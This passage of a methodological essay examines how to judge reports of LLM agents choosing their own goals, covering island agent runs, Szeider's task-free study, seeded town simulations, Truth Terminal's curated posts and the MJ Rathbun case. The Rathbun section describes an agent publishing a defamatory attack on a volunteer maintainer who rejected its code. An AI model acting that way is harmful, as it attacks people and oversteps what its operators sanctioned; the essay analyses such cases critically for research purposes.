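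Groups also need equal time for their counts to be comparable. Six of 13 Opus agents discovered that thrown blocks inherit the body's speed, and none of 13 Sonnet agents did. If the two models were equally likely to make the discovery, all six cases would fall in the Opus group less than 1% of the time. But the Opus agents had 30 hours and the Sonnet agents had ten. Only three Opus agents made the discovery in their first ten hours, and three cases would all fall in the Opus group by chance about 11% of the time.

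Cloos and colleagues give the hour of each discovery, which makes this correction possible. To score play across the three Claude models, they used only the first ten hours of each Opus run. In that fairer comparison, Opus still scored about five times as high as Haiku on each of the four signs of play the judge rated.

### Five runs without the persona file

The researchers also tested whether the persona caused the behaviour. They ran five more Opus agents without the persona file and with a much shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that varied activity on the island does not require the persona file, and it makes it less likely that the agents were simply acting out the words "You get bored easily".

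Five runs can reveal only a large effect, however. Of the 13 agents with the file, 8 reached the Spire. If the file made no difference, and none of the five agents without it had reached the Spire, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If one had, the figure would be 15%. Only a complete absence of successes among the five would therefore have stood out from chance. Even if removing the file had cut the true rate from about 60% to 30%, all five agents would have failed only 17% of the time, so the comparison could easily have missed a persona file that doubled the rate of some activity.

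The researchers compared the activities that agents had recorded in their notes by the end of the run, but those notes don't show how long or how elaborately an agent pursued each one. Neither the catalogue of 682 episodes nor the scoring of play across Claude models covers these five runs. The study therefore doesn't show whether agents without the persona file hold as many ceremonies for lost objects.

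The five agents also kept much of the same setup, including the island, the automatic message to continue doing whatever they wanted, the hourly restarts, and the memory templates. One template is headed "What I Know and I Can Do" and contains instructions to record techniques, mark uncertain beliefs as hypotheses, and note what would confirm or refute them. Reading this every hour gives an agent a reason to run experiments. The five runs show what Opus does without this persona, which is quite different from what it would do with an empty setup.

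### What the press quoted

Several press reports in October 2026 gave the 30 hours and the number of agents but were less careful about which agent did what. Wright's Gizmodo article, *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (2026), said there were thirteen Ekos and described agent 2 at length. That agent lost the ring, the rock and a block in the sea, laid out four other blocks as a memorial, and later built a temple with an obelisk and an altar. Wright identified it by number, so readers can look it up, but credited agent 9's cry, "I'M ON THE SPIRE", only to "one Eko".

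Wright also quotes a description of agent 2 performing "a small rite" at its memorial. The wording appears to come from the catalogue, where the AI judge wrote the titles and summaries. The researchers had asked the judge to write like an attentive ethologist, a scientist who studies animal behaviour, and to preserve whatever made an episode remarkable. Some of the religious tone may therefore be the judge's, and finding out how much would require reading the agent's transcript.

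*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes an agent that learned to make new blocks, drew hearts and pyramids, wrote its name and then mapped constellations such as Cassiopeia. Much of this matches agent 9, but agent 9 wrote its name before it built a heart. Because the passage doesn't give the agent's number, a reader can't tell whether it is a loose account of agent 9 or an accurate account of another agent.

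Other reports left out the distinction between included and excluded runs. In *Τι κάνει μια AI όταν την αφήνεις μόνο του σε ένα νησί*, on the Greek site Techmaniacs, Amprazis (2026) introduced the story by saying that the 13 agents realised they were part of a scientific experiment. Cloos and colleagues describe that realisation in the early runs without a sandbox, and they added the sandbox partly to prevent it.

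Leong (2026) wrote in the HotHardware article *Researchers Leave AI Stranded On A Virtual Island With Strange Results* that the agent "did not sit idle or break down into repetitive loops". The researchers conclude much the same, but they also report periods of resting, and idling that led them to restart the agents every hour. Wright's "thirty uninterrupted hours" also omits these restarts.

The persona file got the worst coverage. In describing the setup, Wright covers the coding assistant and the agent's lobster-shaped body and quotes Cloos on wanting as few constraints as possible, but does not mention the file. In Spain, Qué! added in its headline, *Claude, 30 horas sola en una isla virtual sin instrucciones* (2026), that nobody knows why the AI started to play. "Without instructions" is wrong, though Cloos and colleagues do leave the internal mechanism open. None of the five press pieces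 mentions the persona file, GPT-5.5 or Kimi in its headline or opening summary.

The researchers made this omission easier by referring in their abstract to a "minimal instruction" that named no task. The caption of their first figure says more plainly that they asked the agent to be curious and to explore.

### Ten agents in one town

Each agent in the reported island runs was alone, so the 13 runs gave 13 separate observations of the same setup. The early agents that found one another's runs would not have given separate observations, because one agent's idea could have spread to the next.

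Repeated tests don't always add observations either. To see whether agents had learned anything on the island, Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of one technique from agent 2's notes. In one-hour tests, the agent built an average of six five-block towers with the original notes and two with the edited ones. They tested each version five times, but they point out that these were repeated tests of a single agent's history.

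The simulated towns that the company Emergence AI presented in May 2026 raise the problem on a larger scale. The company simulated five worlds of ten agents each, apparently with one run per condition. Agents in a town respond to one another, as they did on Moltbook, so they are not fifty independent observations, and having fifty agents instead of 13 does not by itself make the evidence stronger.

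For estimating how agents behave on average, a town of m agents is equivalent to about m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent agents, where r is the average correlation between agents in the same town. Ten agents are equivalent to about five independent agents if the correlation is 0.1, and to about 1.8 if it is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more agents barely helps, because even a thousand are equivalent to only about two.

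Comparing conditions is harder still, because with one town per condition, nobody can tell how much two towns would differ under the same condition. The island runs show how much single agents can differ. If two of the 13 Opus agents are picked at random, there is a 51% chance that one reached the Spire and the other did not. If five are picked, there is only a 4% chance that all five had the same outcome. If those five runs had each been labeled as a different model, ordinary variation between runs would very likely have looked like a difference between models. A town's average may vary less than a single agent's result because it combines ten agents, or more because their interactions amplify small chance differences. Researchers would need to repeat the same town to find out which.

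Anyone judging the towns should therefore check Emergence AI's own report for repeated runs before reading much into a contrast between worlds. They should also check the roles and rules. If the setup made one agent a mayor or scheduled an election, a political campaign would be expected. If the rules differed from world to world, they could cause a contrast between two towns even if the agents were identical.

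## Read the setup for goals that were already in it

All 13 agents in the main island group took up activities that nobody had assigned, but all 13 started from the same setup. Counting runs shows how reliably a model and a setup together produce a behaviour. To judge how much of the behaviour came from the setup, a reader has to take each line of the setup and ask what an agent that simply followed it would do.

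### What each line can supply

Some lines in the setup name an activity for the agent, and they aren't always in the system prompt. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session without an explicit task. An automatic message started the session after the user had been away for 30 minutes, and the agent chose its work from built-in routines for patrol and self-improvement. If such an agent spends the night inspecting files and building tools for itself, it is following its developers' routines.

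Other lines in the setup encourage initiative, either openly, with words such as "curious" and "proactive", or indirectly, through a rule. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents a budget, charged them for each call to the model and treated an empty budget as death. One agent, sami, later compiled its essays into a book and sold a copy for $5. Nobody had assigned the book, but the researchers' rules gave sami a reason to earn money.

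A setup can also prevent an agent from stopping, as the island's automatic message did, so thirty hours of activity in such a setup is not evidence that the agent is persistent.

Tools and surroundings make some projects more likely than others. An island with twelve loose cubes favours building, and a forum favours posting. Missing tools also affect the results. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed agents in folders of public-service records, mostly without a specific task. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so the researchers could only record inaction.

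The last part to read is the memory template. An agent that finds an empty heading such as "Current projects" in its notes will probably fill it in, and it will then see its own entry at the start of every later session.

A simple check is to show the setup to someone who doesn't know the results and ask what the agent will do. If they guess that it will pick a topic and keep notes, a report that it did so adds little. Behavior they could not have guessed deserves a closer look.

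### Szeider's task-free agents

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) is a good study to practice on because its prompt is published. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a loop without a task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, 18 runs in total. The agents could store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, and the text that ended one cycle became the input for the next. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns.

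| Pattern | Runs | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic production: projects with plans and deliverables | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) | An o3 agent designed a variant of an ant-colony search algorithm, wrote code for it and found four bugs |
| Methodological self-inquiry: experiments on the agent's own thinking | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) | A Gemini agent predicted its own next action and was wrong |
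| Recursive conceptualization: philosophy about the agent's own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) | An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus to the value of a finite existence |

Szeider attributes these patterns to the simple instruction to "do what you want" and writes that the philosophical text arose without any prompting towards it. The full prompt contains much more than that instruction.

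| Wording in the prompt | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| "designed for continuous exploration" | An activity, and a purpose for the agent |
| "You exist in cycles" | No way to stop, and a curious fact about the agent's own existence |
| "a private note to yourself" | The practice of writing to itself |
| "a database of memories" | The means to continue a project across cycles |
| "you must proactively choose what to explore" | An order to take the initiative |

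An agent that sat idle for ten cycles would have disobeyed this prompt, so it is not surprising that all 18 agents took something up. One o3 agent adopted the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", which ends with words from the prompt.

The prompt also supplies a subject, since apart from technical instructions it is almost entirely about the agent's own cycles, memories and relation to the operator. An agent that must explore and has little else to work with can easily begin with itself, as 11 of the 18 did in one way or another. The other seven had the same prompt and chose other subjects, so the wording did not determine the choice. The prompt included an order to explore but no mention of ants, so the idea of adding a "negative pheromone" to steer the search away from bad routes came from the agent and its training.

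The memory template also explains why every agent produced structured loops of reflection and planning, which Szeider concludes emerged spontaneously. The program carried each cycle's output into the next through what Szeider calls a "reflection and plan" template, so the setup already supplied that structure.

Once an agent has read its operator's replies, they are part of the setup too. The operator of a public agent can step in at any time. Szeider's operator answered only when an agent wrote first, but the replies still had visible effects. The Gemini agent in the self-inquiry group began by asking what it was for. The operator replied that the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them", and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. The operator approved its definition, supplied examples and later answered a question about its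 environment. By the seventh cycle, the agent had combined its purpose, curiosity, emergence and environment into one account of itself, and the operator had helped with at least three of those four parts.

Something similar happened to the Opus agent, which turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories after the operator questioned its use of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Near the end, it asked about the "win condition" of their exchange, and the operator replied that this was not an infinite game, "since I'm mortal". The agent's closing thoughts on finitude developed from that remark.

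Some models had many more of these exchanges than others. Sonnet agents sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, Opus agents 7.7 and Gemini agents 5.3, and all nine of their runs fell into the two introspective patterns. GPT-5 agents sent 2.3 and o3 agents 0.7, and all six of their runs were productive. Introspective agents may have more questions for an operator, or the answers may have made them more introspective. Sending every agent the same fixed reply would help distinguish between these explanations.

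### How stable the differences between models are

Szeider argues that the patterns reflect lasting differences between models, because GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects and Opus always chose philosophy. This consistency is some evidence for his claim. If the 18 labels fell at random, regardless of model, three or more of the six models would have three matching runs only about 1% of the time.

But Szeider also calls the behaviour of these models deterministic. Three matching runs out of three cannot support that, because the true rate could be as low as 37% by the bound given earlier. The runs also used low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2, so they may resemble one another more than runs at an ordinary temperature would, and show less of the model's range. Low temperature did not guarantee agreement, though, since Grok ran at temperature 0 and was the only model to show all three patterns.

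Opus also had more room for long reflections than Sonnet, because its limit was 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) per response and Sonnet's was 1,200. Some labels were close calls. Szeider put one Grok run under production but noted its "philosophical undertones". Moving it to another category would change the counts to 6, 4 and 8, but not the contrast between GPT-5 and Opus.

A bigger limitation is that every run used the same prompt, which described a cyclical, exploring agent. The study gives fair evidence that GPT-5 and Opus respond differently to that prompt, but it cannot show whether Opus would philosophise under a prompt that never mentioned its existence.

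### What designers planted in three simulations

Researchers often seed a run by placing an idea in one or more agents beforehand to see how the others respond to it. Seeding is a sound way to study how ideas spread, and it misleads readers only when they aren't told about it.

The Valentine's Day party in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a goal that was already in the setup. The researchers simulated a small town of 25 agents over two days. Before the start, they gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a party at a café from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. They also wrote that another agent, Maria, had a crush on Klaus, and that a third, Sam, was running for mayor.

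The agents did the rest. Isabella invited guests and decorated the café, Maria helped and asked Klaus to come, and 12 other agents had heard about the party by the end. Five of the 12 came. Four of the other seven told the researchers that they were interested but had made no plan to go. Park and colleagues traced each agent's knowledge of the party to a conversation in its memory, which ruled out the possibility that an agent had made it up and happened to be right. They also mention the seeded intention in their abstract. They showed that agents can pass on a plan and partly carry it out. To learn whether the agents would ever arrange a party unasked, researchers would have to run the simulation without giving Isabella that intention.

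The religion in *Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, was seeded more heavily. In a single Minecraft simulation of 500 agents, the company made 20 of them priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion. One priest's configuration includes the line that it "cannot help but continue to invite others". Altera calls the religion a "fixed doctrine" and presents it as a controlled contrast to ideas the agents came up with themselves, such as the pranks popular in one town.

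The other agents' contribution was to spread the religion. Priests and converts carried it to new towns, and the number of converts was still rising after two hours. But Altera counted an agent as a convert if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". The figures therefore measure how far talk of the religion spread, since an agent that named the faith while turning a priest down would have counted as a convert, and agents were never removed from the count.

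News reports gave the setup less emphasis. OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* repeated the headline and opening of an *MIT Technology Review* story. The opening lists the spread of a religion among the things the agents did when "left to their own devices". Schwartz's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft*, for TechRadar, covered the same experiment. The *MIT Technology Review* and TechRadar articles both mention the seeded priests further down, but readers couldn't infer this from the headlines. Altera was more modest, writing that its agents lacked robust drives such as curiosity and survival, and that models trained on human knowledge could not show how institutions arise from nothing.

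In SpaceMolt, an online space game for AI agents, the agents' own goals are harder to separate from those in the setup. *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026), by the game's developers, describes the religion that formed there. The developers had planted a giant relic called the Array, a mystery about a signal from deep space, and a rule that the quest needed 20 investigators in total. Agents decided that the Array was sorting minds, and a faction called the Cult of the Signal built a theology around the mystery. Players also misread the rule as requiring all 20 investigators at the same moment, and set a date for a gathering. The developers noticed but chose not to correct them. Then, also without the developers planning it, agents from four factions worked together to repair a failing space station near the relic.

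The order of events is unclear because, according to the same post, the cult formed before the quest's story existed or around the same time. If the cult came first, the quest can't have inspired it. The developer had used Claude to write the quest, and the agent that founded the cult also ran on Claude. Two copies of one model can produce similar stories without either having read the other's, so the resemblance is weak evidence of any interaction between the agents.

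The developers can confirm only their own side of the setup. Each agent's owner writes its instructions, and Gizmodo's *‘Players’ of an MMORPG for AI Agents Spontaneously Generated Their Own Religion* points out that owners may act as "observers and coaches". In their post, the developers also describe an agent called Bansky that always writes in verse, although it remembers nothing from earlier sessions. They treat this as an emergent personality. The habit probably comes from something that stays the same between sessions, and the owner's prompt is an obvious candidate. The developers generated the post with Claude, partly from automated daily summaries, and warn that some details may be wrong.

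Gizmodo's article explains both the quest and the misunderstanding, despite its headline. Notebookcheck reported that 700 agents had founded the religion, but in the developers' post, 700 is roughly the number of agents online at any time. The religion was one of 86 factions, and six agents had confirmed they would attend the gathering.

### Remove a part and run it again

Reading a setup suggests possible causes of a behaviour, and an ablation can test them by repeating the runs without the suspected part. Prompt variation is similar, but the researcher rewrites a part instead of removing it.

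In *Project Sid*, Altera ran villages of 30 agents that differed only in a one-sentence community goal. Agents became scouts and strategists only in villages with a military goal, and curators and collectors only in villages with an artistic one. In another comparison, Altera removed the component that let agents keep track of what others were doing, and the agents drifted between similar roles without specialising. The goal therefore influenced which roles appeared, but agents needed the component to form lasting roles at all.

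Ablations work best when the agents start again from the beginning. Park and colleagues tested the value of memory, planning and reflection by cutting off access to them during interviews, after the agents had run through two simulated days with everything switched on. Human judges found the answers less believable with each part removed. The researchers avoided full reruns because the simulations would have diverged and become hard to compare. For a spontaneous project, that divergence matters because it can show whether the project would have started without the missing part.

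An agent's memory also needs to be checked for goals. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), researchers swapped memories between an agent with an authoritarian persona and an ordinary one, but left their personas unchanged. Both then scored between the authoritarian agent and the ordinary ones on a personality test. So notes from an earlier session can steer an agent as a persona does, and a report that includes only the original prompt omits them.

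An ablation that changes nothing can be misleading, because two parts of a setup may each be enough to produce the behaviour. For instance, when Cloos and colleagues removed the persona file on the island, the automatic message inviting the agent to continue was still there. Researchers can check for this by removing parts in pairs, or by starting from a bare setup and adding one part at a time. Testing every combination of five parts takes 32 versions, each run enough times to show a difference.

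OpenLife shows how hard it is to interpret changes made in a live project. OpenClaw's default prompt included the clause "You have no independent goals" and told agents not to seek power or their own survival. In late April 2026, Masumori and colleagues deleted this clause and described each agent as "artificial life, living in the real world". They also relabeled Assistant and User as Self and Other in its transcripts. The number of messages agents sent when nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes then rose steeply. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate emergence from the effects of this new framing. Because they made several changes close together and ran no unchanged agents alongside, nobody can tell which edit mattered most.

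### If no setup is neutral

One could object that this kind of reading will always find something in the setup to explain an agent's goals. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) notes that an agent may set its own immediate goals, but its implementation or system prompt always constrains them, even when the prompt is as vague as an order to maximise its creative impact. An empty prompt wouldn't solve this, because the tools, the surroundings and the model's training would remain. Defaults aren't neutral either. A quiet agent under OpenClaw's old clause had been told to have no goals, so its quietness reveals little about what it would otherwise do.

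The objection is right about any single setup, but a researcher can compare setups and see which behaviours change. Kozachek and Srivastava did this with ten models, running each in four simulated workplaces under four prompts, 15 times per combination, for a total of 2,400 runs. Three prompts were open-ended: "Do what you want", "Explore the environment and decide what to do" and "You have no assigned task". The fourth asked for a short summary file. They compared the results with 1,000 runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder.

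The agent produced a file or a task of its own in 86.0% of the workplace runs with an explicit task, but in only 18.7% of those with open-ended prompts. In 80.3% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file before reaching the limit on turns or time, and spent most of its turns listing and rereading files. The models were mostly small or no longer current, so these rates are weak evidence about today's best agents. Still, they show that freedom alone doesn't reliably produce a project, and that Szeider's order to "proactively choose" may have mattered.

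In this group of models, being productive was partly a trait of the model, while reading the available files depended much more on the setting. The share of open-ended workplace runs that produced something ranged from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, a much larger difference than any between prompts. However, more than half of Apertus's runs contained only filler, such as files containing "hello world". Models ranked similarly on this measure in the workplaces and the nearly empty folder, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the same order. The correlation for how often models read the available files was only 0.19.

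How often a model produced something depended on the setup. Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 10.7% of runs in the nearly empty folder and 32.2% in the workplaces, while Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 49.3% to 33.9%. Kozachek and Srivastava also found that individual models' rates changed with the wording of the prompt. A report that gives a rate from one setup should therefore name the setup along with the model.

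To test where a particular project came from, the most informative change is a setup that suggests a different topic. Suppose Opus received a prompt about tides, with no mention of cycles or memories, and still turned to its own nature in most runs. The prompt would then be an unlikely source, and the evidence that the model tends toward this topic would be much stronger than three runs under Szeider's prompt can provide. If Opus wrote about tides instead, its earlier philosophical projects would look like a response to the original wording.

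## Establish what the operator did during the run

A published setup does not show what the operator did once the run had started. Readers know how the operator's replies influenced Szeider's agents only because Szeider recorded the exchanges. Many operators of public agents publish no such record. A reader judging how much the operator did needs to know which interventions were possible and what evidence each would leave.

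### From restarting a run to writing the text

The table runs from the weakest intervention to the strongest.

| What the operator does | What it adds | Trace in private records | Trace in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts a dull run | Another chance of a striking result | Extra session files, charges for unpublished runs | Usually none |
| Sends short encouraging replies | Permission to go on, sometimes a direction | User messages in the transcript | A change of course with no visible cause |
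| Chooses among drafts | A preference for some kinds of text | Several model outputs for one post | Usually none |
| Approves each act | A veto | A pause between draft and act | Posts bunched in the operator's waking hours |
| Edits | Some of the wording | A mismatch between model output and published text | A later revision, if the edit follows publication |
| Writes the text | All of the wording | A published text with no matching output | A change in style, spelling or punctuation |

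This order is rough, since an operator who approves every act without reading it contributes less than one who picks each post from fifty drafts. The effect of choosing is easy to underestimate because the model still writes every published word. Suppose one draft in twenty is outlandish. An operator who always posts the first draft will post something outlandish 5% of the time, while one who asks for ten drafts and posts the strangest will do so about 40% of the time. If the agent later reads its own posts, each choice also affects later drafts.

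The private records are far more useful than the public ones. The most useful is a full transcript that marks the source of each message, because a heartbeat prompt can otherwise look like a message from a person.

A commit history can't prove whether the agent or its operator made a change. A commit is a saved change to a set of files in the version-control program Git. It carries an author's name and a date, but both come from the computer that made the commit, and whoever controls that computer can alter them. A hosting site such as GitHub keeps its own record of when changes arrive, which is harder to fake. However, an operator who uses the agent's account leaves the same trace in that record as the agent would.

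### Truth Terminal's unseen drafts

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that has posted on X since June 2024. That October, the newsletter The Donut (2024) called it the first known autonomous AI millionaire. According to Daily Dot, the story spread after the account AISafetyMemes posted a summary. Daily Dot took the summary to mean that the AI was worth $150 million, but in the post that sum was the value of a cryptocurrency the AI had supposedly spawned.

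Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from New Zealand, made the bot. Walker's *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, an October 2025 BBC profile based partly on interviews with Ayrey, reports that the bot reads its feed and generates possible replies but cannot post without his input. Ayrey told the BBC that full autonomy would be easy to arrange but irresponsible. If the bot is about to post something truly horrible, he prompts it for more responses and tries to select the one that best represents what the AI intends.

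In an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, published as *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey described the choice a little differently. He talks of selecting branches, finding the salient parts and working his way towards novelty. If he picks the most novel draft rather than the most representative one, the feed shows the model's extremes rather than what it usually writes. Ayrey doesn't say in either interview how many drafts he sees for each post or how many he rejects, and followers see only the ones he approved. The bot often posts dozens of times a day, so even a mild preference, applied across thousands of posts, could have shaped its public character.

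Ayrey's influence began before Truth Terminal's first post. The bot's favourite subject is Goatse, an obscene image that pranksters have passed around since 1999. The Donut traced this interest to two Claude chatbots that became obsessed with old memes while talking to each other. Walker adds that Ayrey goaded them. Ayrey then trained Truth Terminal, which is built on Meta's Llama model, on transcripts of conversations in which he tried to talk Claude into saying things it shouldn't. He had also used those conversations as a diary. He argues that the bot's range goes far beyond what he discussed with Claude, and that the training only gave access to material already in Llama. That may be true, but testing it would require giving the same prompts to Llama without his training.

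According to Ayrey, neither he nor the bot created the token that made the bot rich. On 10 October 2024, an anonymous account with few followers replied to one of the bot's Goatse posts with a link to a new memecoin, Goatseus Maximus or $GOAT. The interview's introduction also credits crypto traders with creating the coin. Holders of such coins often give large amounts to a public figure in the hope of an endorsement, and Ayrey says this happened here.

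Before the bot endorsed $GOAT, Ayrey asked it several times whether it supported or condemned the coin. He says basically every answer was an endorsement, so he approved the post. This is much better than picking a favourite draft, because it shows what the model usually does in that situation. If there were five answers and all agreed, the true rate would be at least 55%, by the bound for small samples given earlier. However, support for a coin named after the bot's favourite subject is unsurprising, and a person still decided to publish the post.

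Calling the bot a "millionaire" can also mislead, because people controlled the wallets. Walker gives two figures for the peak value of the bot's holdings in 2025, about $50 million and more than $66 million. Ayrey was setting up a non-profit to own the wallets until the law lets an AI hold property. The bot lists goals such as planting trees and investing in real estate, and Ayrey asks what it wants and then tries to carry it out.

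Ayrey's admission that he chose the bot's posts is more credible than a denial would have been, because a bot that ran itself would have attracted more publicity. The admission does, however, protect him from the charge of recklessness. His claims that the bot was autonomous deserve more caution. The investor Marc Andreessen gave the project $50,000 in Bitcoin in the summer of 2024, and Ayrey says that Andreessen first checked privately that the bot was truly autonomous. Andreessen did not respond to the BBC. Whatever his check involved, he apparently did not see Ayrey's selection of posts as an obstacle.

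On this evidence, the model wrote the posts and Ayrey decided which ones the public saw. A stranger made the coin, and speculators supplied the money. Ayrey told the Collective Intelligence Project that he was unsure where the agent was in all this, since the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf and its ideas had led other people to make coins. That is a claim about the model's influence, but we can't tell from the posts what Truth Terminal would have done without him.

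### MJ Rathbun's attack on a maintainer

Ayrey explained his part in interviews under his own name. The operator of MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, was anonymous and at first silent, so outsiders had to start with the traces the agent left. In February 2026 the agent proposed a code change to Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then published a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh's character and linked to it under the closed proposal.

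In the opening summary of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), the first of four posts, Shambaugh wrote that the agent had acted autonomously, although nobody yet knew who ran it. When the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the summary in *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026), a reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could know the agent had acted autonomously without seeing the prompt. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might do such a thing by itself, but that an operator could also easily prompt it to do so while staying in full control.

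*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own account, lists the commands with which the agent looked up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions, uploaded the attack and commented on the proposal. It also records that the agent deleted its first comment because the link was wrong, and saved the post in two folders because it had confused two website formats. These details fit a program working through errors, but an agent following an order would have produced the same list, and a person with the account's password could have typed every command.

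After the operator came forward, Shambaugh set out three explanations in the fourth post on The Shamblog and gave his odds for each:

- The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval (75%).
- The operator ordered the attack, or saw it happening and approved it (20%).
- There was no agent, and a person wrote the attack or prompted a chatbot for it by hand (5%).

### Fifty-nine hours on GitHub

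Shambaugh had asked readers for help in studying the account's activity, and Robert Lehmann sent a spreadsheet showing how to do it. Shambaugh collected a fuller set of data from GitHub and published it with his third post. He reported on The Shamblog that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this period. He took this pattern as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time.

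The record is good evidence that a program was running and strong evidence against the third explanation, because one person is very unlikely to keep up such a rhythm for 59 hours. It barely helps distinguish between the first two explanations. An operator could have typed a single sentence in the eighth hour, and the GitHub data would look exactly the same. Even if the data ruled out the third explanation, and the ratio between Shambaugh's odds for the other two stayed the same, the probability that the agent acted alone would rise only from 75% to 79%.

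Shambaugh also examined the agent's activity by time of day, but concluded that the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake, because much of the activity was responding to other people. The same problem affects any agent that answers humans. Timing analysis across a whole platform can compare many accounts, which isn't possible with a single case. He later found clues to the operator's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt. A confirmed time zone would have helped a little, by showing whether the operator was likely to have been asleep when the attack was posted.

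The style of the attack, like the activity, suggests that a model wrote it. The text has the bold type, headings and short lead-in questions typical of AI writing, and it contains false statements of the kind that models invent. The agent also researched and published long posts faster than a person could have written them by hand. This evidence does not indicate who asked for the text.

### What the operator admitted and denied

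The operator's statement describes the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no company would have the full picture. As a result, no single company could now confirm the whole story from its logs.

According to the statement, the operator told the agent to set timers for nearly everything, including checking mentions, finding projects, proposing changes and replying to comments. The operator also told it to keep a website and write often about its work and its dealings on GitHub. A blog post about a rejected proposal was therefore within its instructions. It is still unclear why the agent turned the post into a personal attack.

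The operator's messages during the run were mostly five to ten words long, such as a question about what code the agent had fixed. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". On the scale above, this is a short reply with no content for the agent to repeat. But the operator was telling the agent to stop checking with a human, and that probably mattered more than any encouragement.

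The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. As Shambaugh quotes it, the statement includes the clause "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing. The operator says that after the agent reported the angry reaction, they replied only that it should act more professionally. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six more days.

A denial like this is weak evidence. If an operator who had ordered the attack would deny it nine times out of ten, and an innocent one would always deny it, the denial multiplies the odds of innocence by only about 1.1. The embarrassing parts of the statement, such as the instruction not to ask, are stronger evidence because a person trying to look blameless would have left them out. But they are admissions of neglect, which someone hiding a direct order might find convenient to make.

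The agent and the operator also gave different accounts of what the operator told it. Before the operator came forward, the agent wrote in a comment that it had been told to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste tokens arguing. It said this guidance came after the attack, which supports the operator's order of events, but the operator later quoted different words as their only response. Either the operator said more than they admitted, or the agent's version was wrong. The second is quite possible, since the agent named itself as its own operator in the same comment, and Shambaugh advised against relying on it.

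The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports the denial as a claim. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the deployer as unknown.

### Who wrote the persona file

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, which opens by describing the agent as important and a "scientific programming God". Its instructions are to hold strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech, not stand down when right, and not let humans or AI intimidate it. However, the rule described as the only real one is not to be an asshole or leak private information. The file lacks the instruction in OpenClaw's default template to check before taking unrequested public actions.

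Shambaugh's first explanation has two versions, depending on who wrote these instructions. If the operator wrote them, the attack was a foreseeable result of a combative setup. If the agent wrote them, by repeatedly revising a file it was invited to edit, its character may have drifted with little human direction. The second version matters more for goal formation, because the agent would have supplied some of the aims it later acted on.

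The operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech were added to the file, and noted that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early in the run. But the free speech line contains the misspelling "1st ammendment", and the opening has "Your" for "You're". Models rarely make such mistakes unprompted, so a person probably wrote at least those words.

Punctuation is another small clue. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's statement had curly apostrophes while the agent's posts had plain ones, and inferred that the operator had written the statement in a word processor. In the copy of SOUL.md on his blog, the passage about not standing down also has curly apostrophes, while the rest of the file has plain ones, so that passage probably came from a different source. A person may have pasted it in, or one of the several models the operator used may have produced it.

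The agent published most of the same file in its own post, and Shambaugh counts the match in favour of the operator's account. But the operator had already shown that they could upload to the agent's website, so the two copies are not independent. Dated versions of the file would be much better evidence, and Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward.

The Decoder's subheading states that the personality file "drove" the aggression. That is a reasonable guess, but supporting it would require an ablation. A researcher could give copies of the agent a mock project, reject their code, and compare how often copies with and without the combative lines attack the maintainer.

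### The remaining evidence about Rathbun

Several other facts in Shambaugh's list seem to favour one explanation, but most have an ordinary alternative.

| Evidence | Shambaugh's reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| The agent apologised and attacked nobody else | A troll would not have done this | The operator's message about acting professionally may have prompted the apology |
| The attack stayed online after the apology | No operator was present | By their own account, the operator was reading the agent's reports and replying |
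| The operator waited six days to come forward | They did not regret an accident | Fear of public anger would cause the same delay |
| A RATHBUN coin appeared an hour or two after the story went viral | A possible profit motive, though outsiders more likely made it | Outsiders also made $GOAT without any part in the bot's posts |
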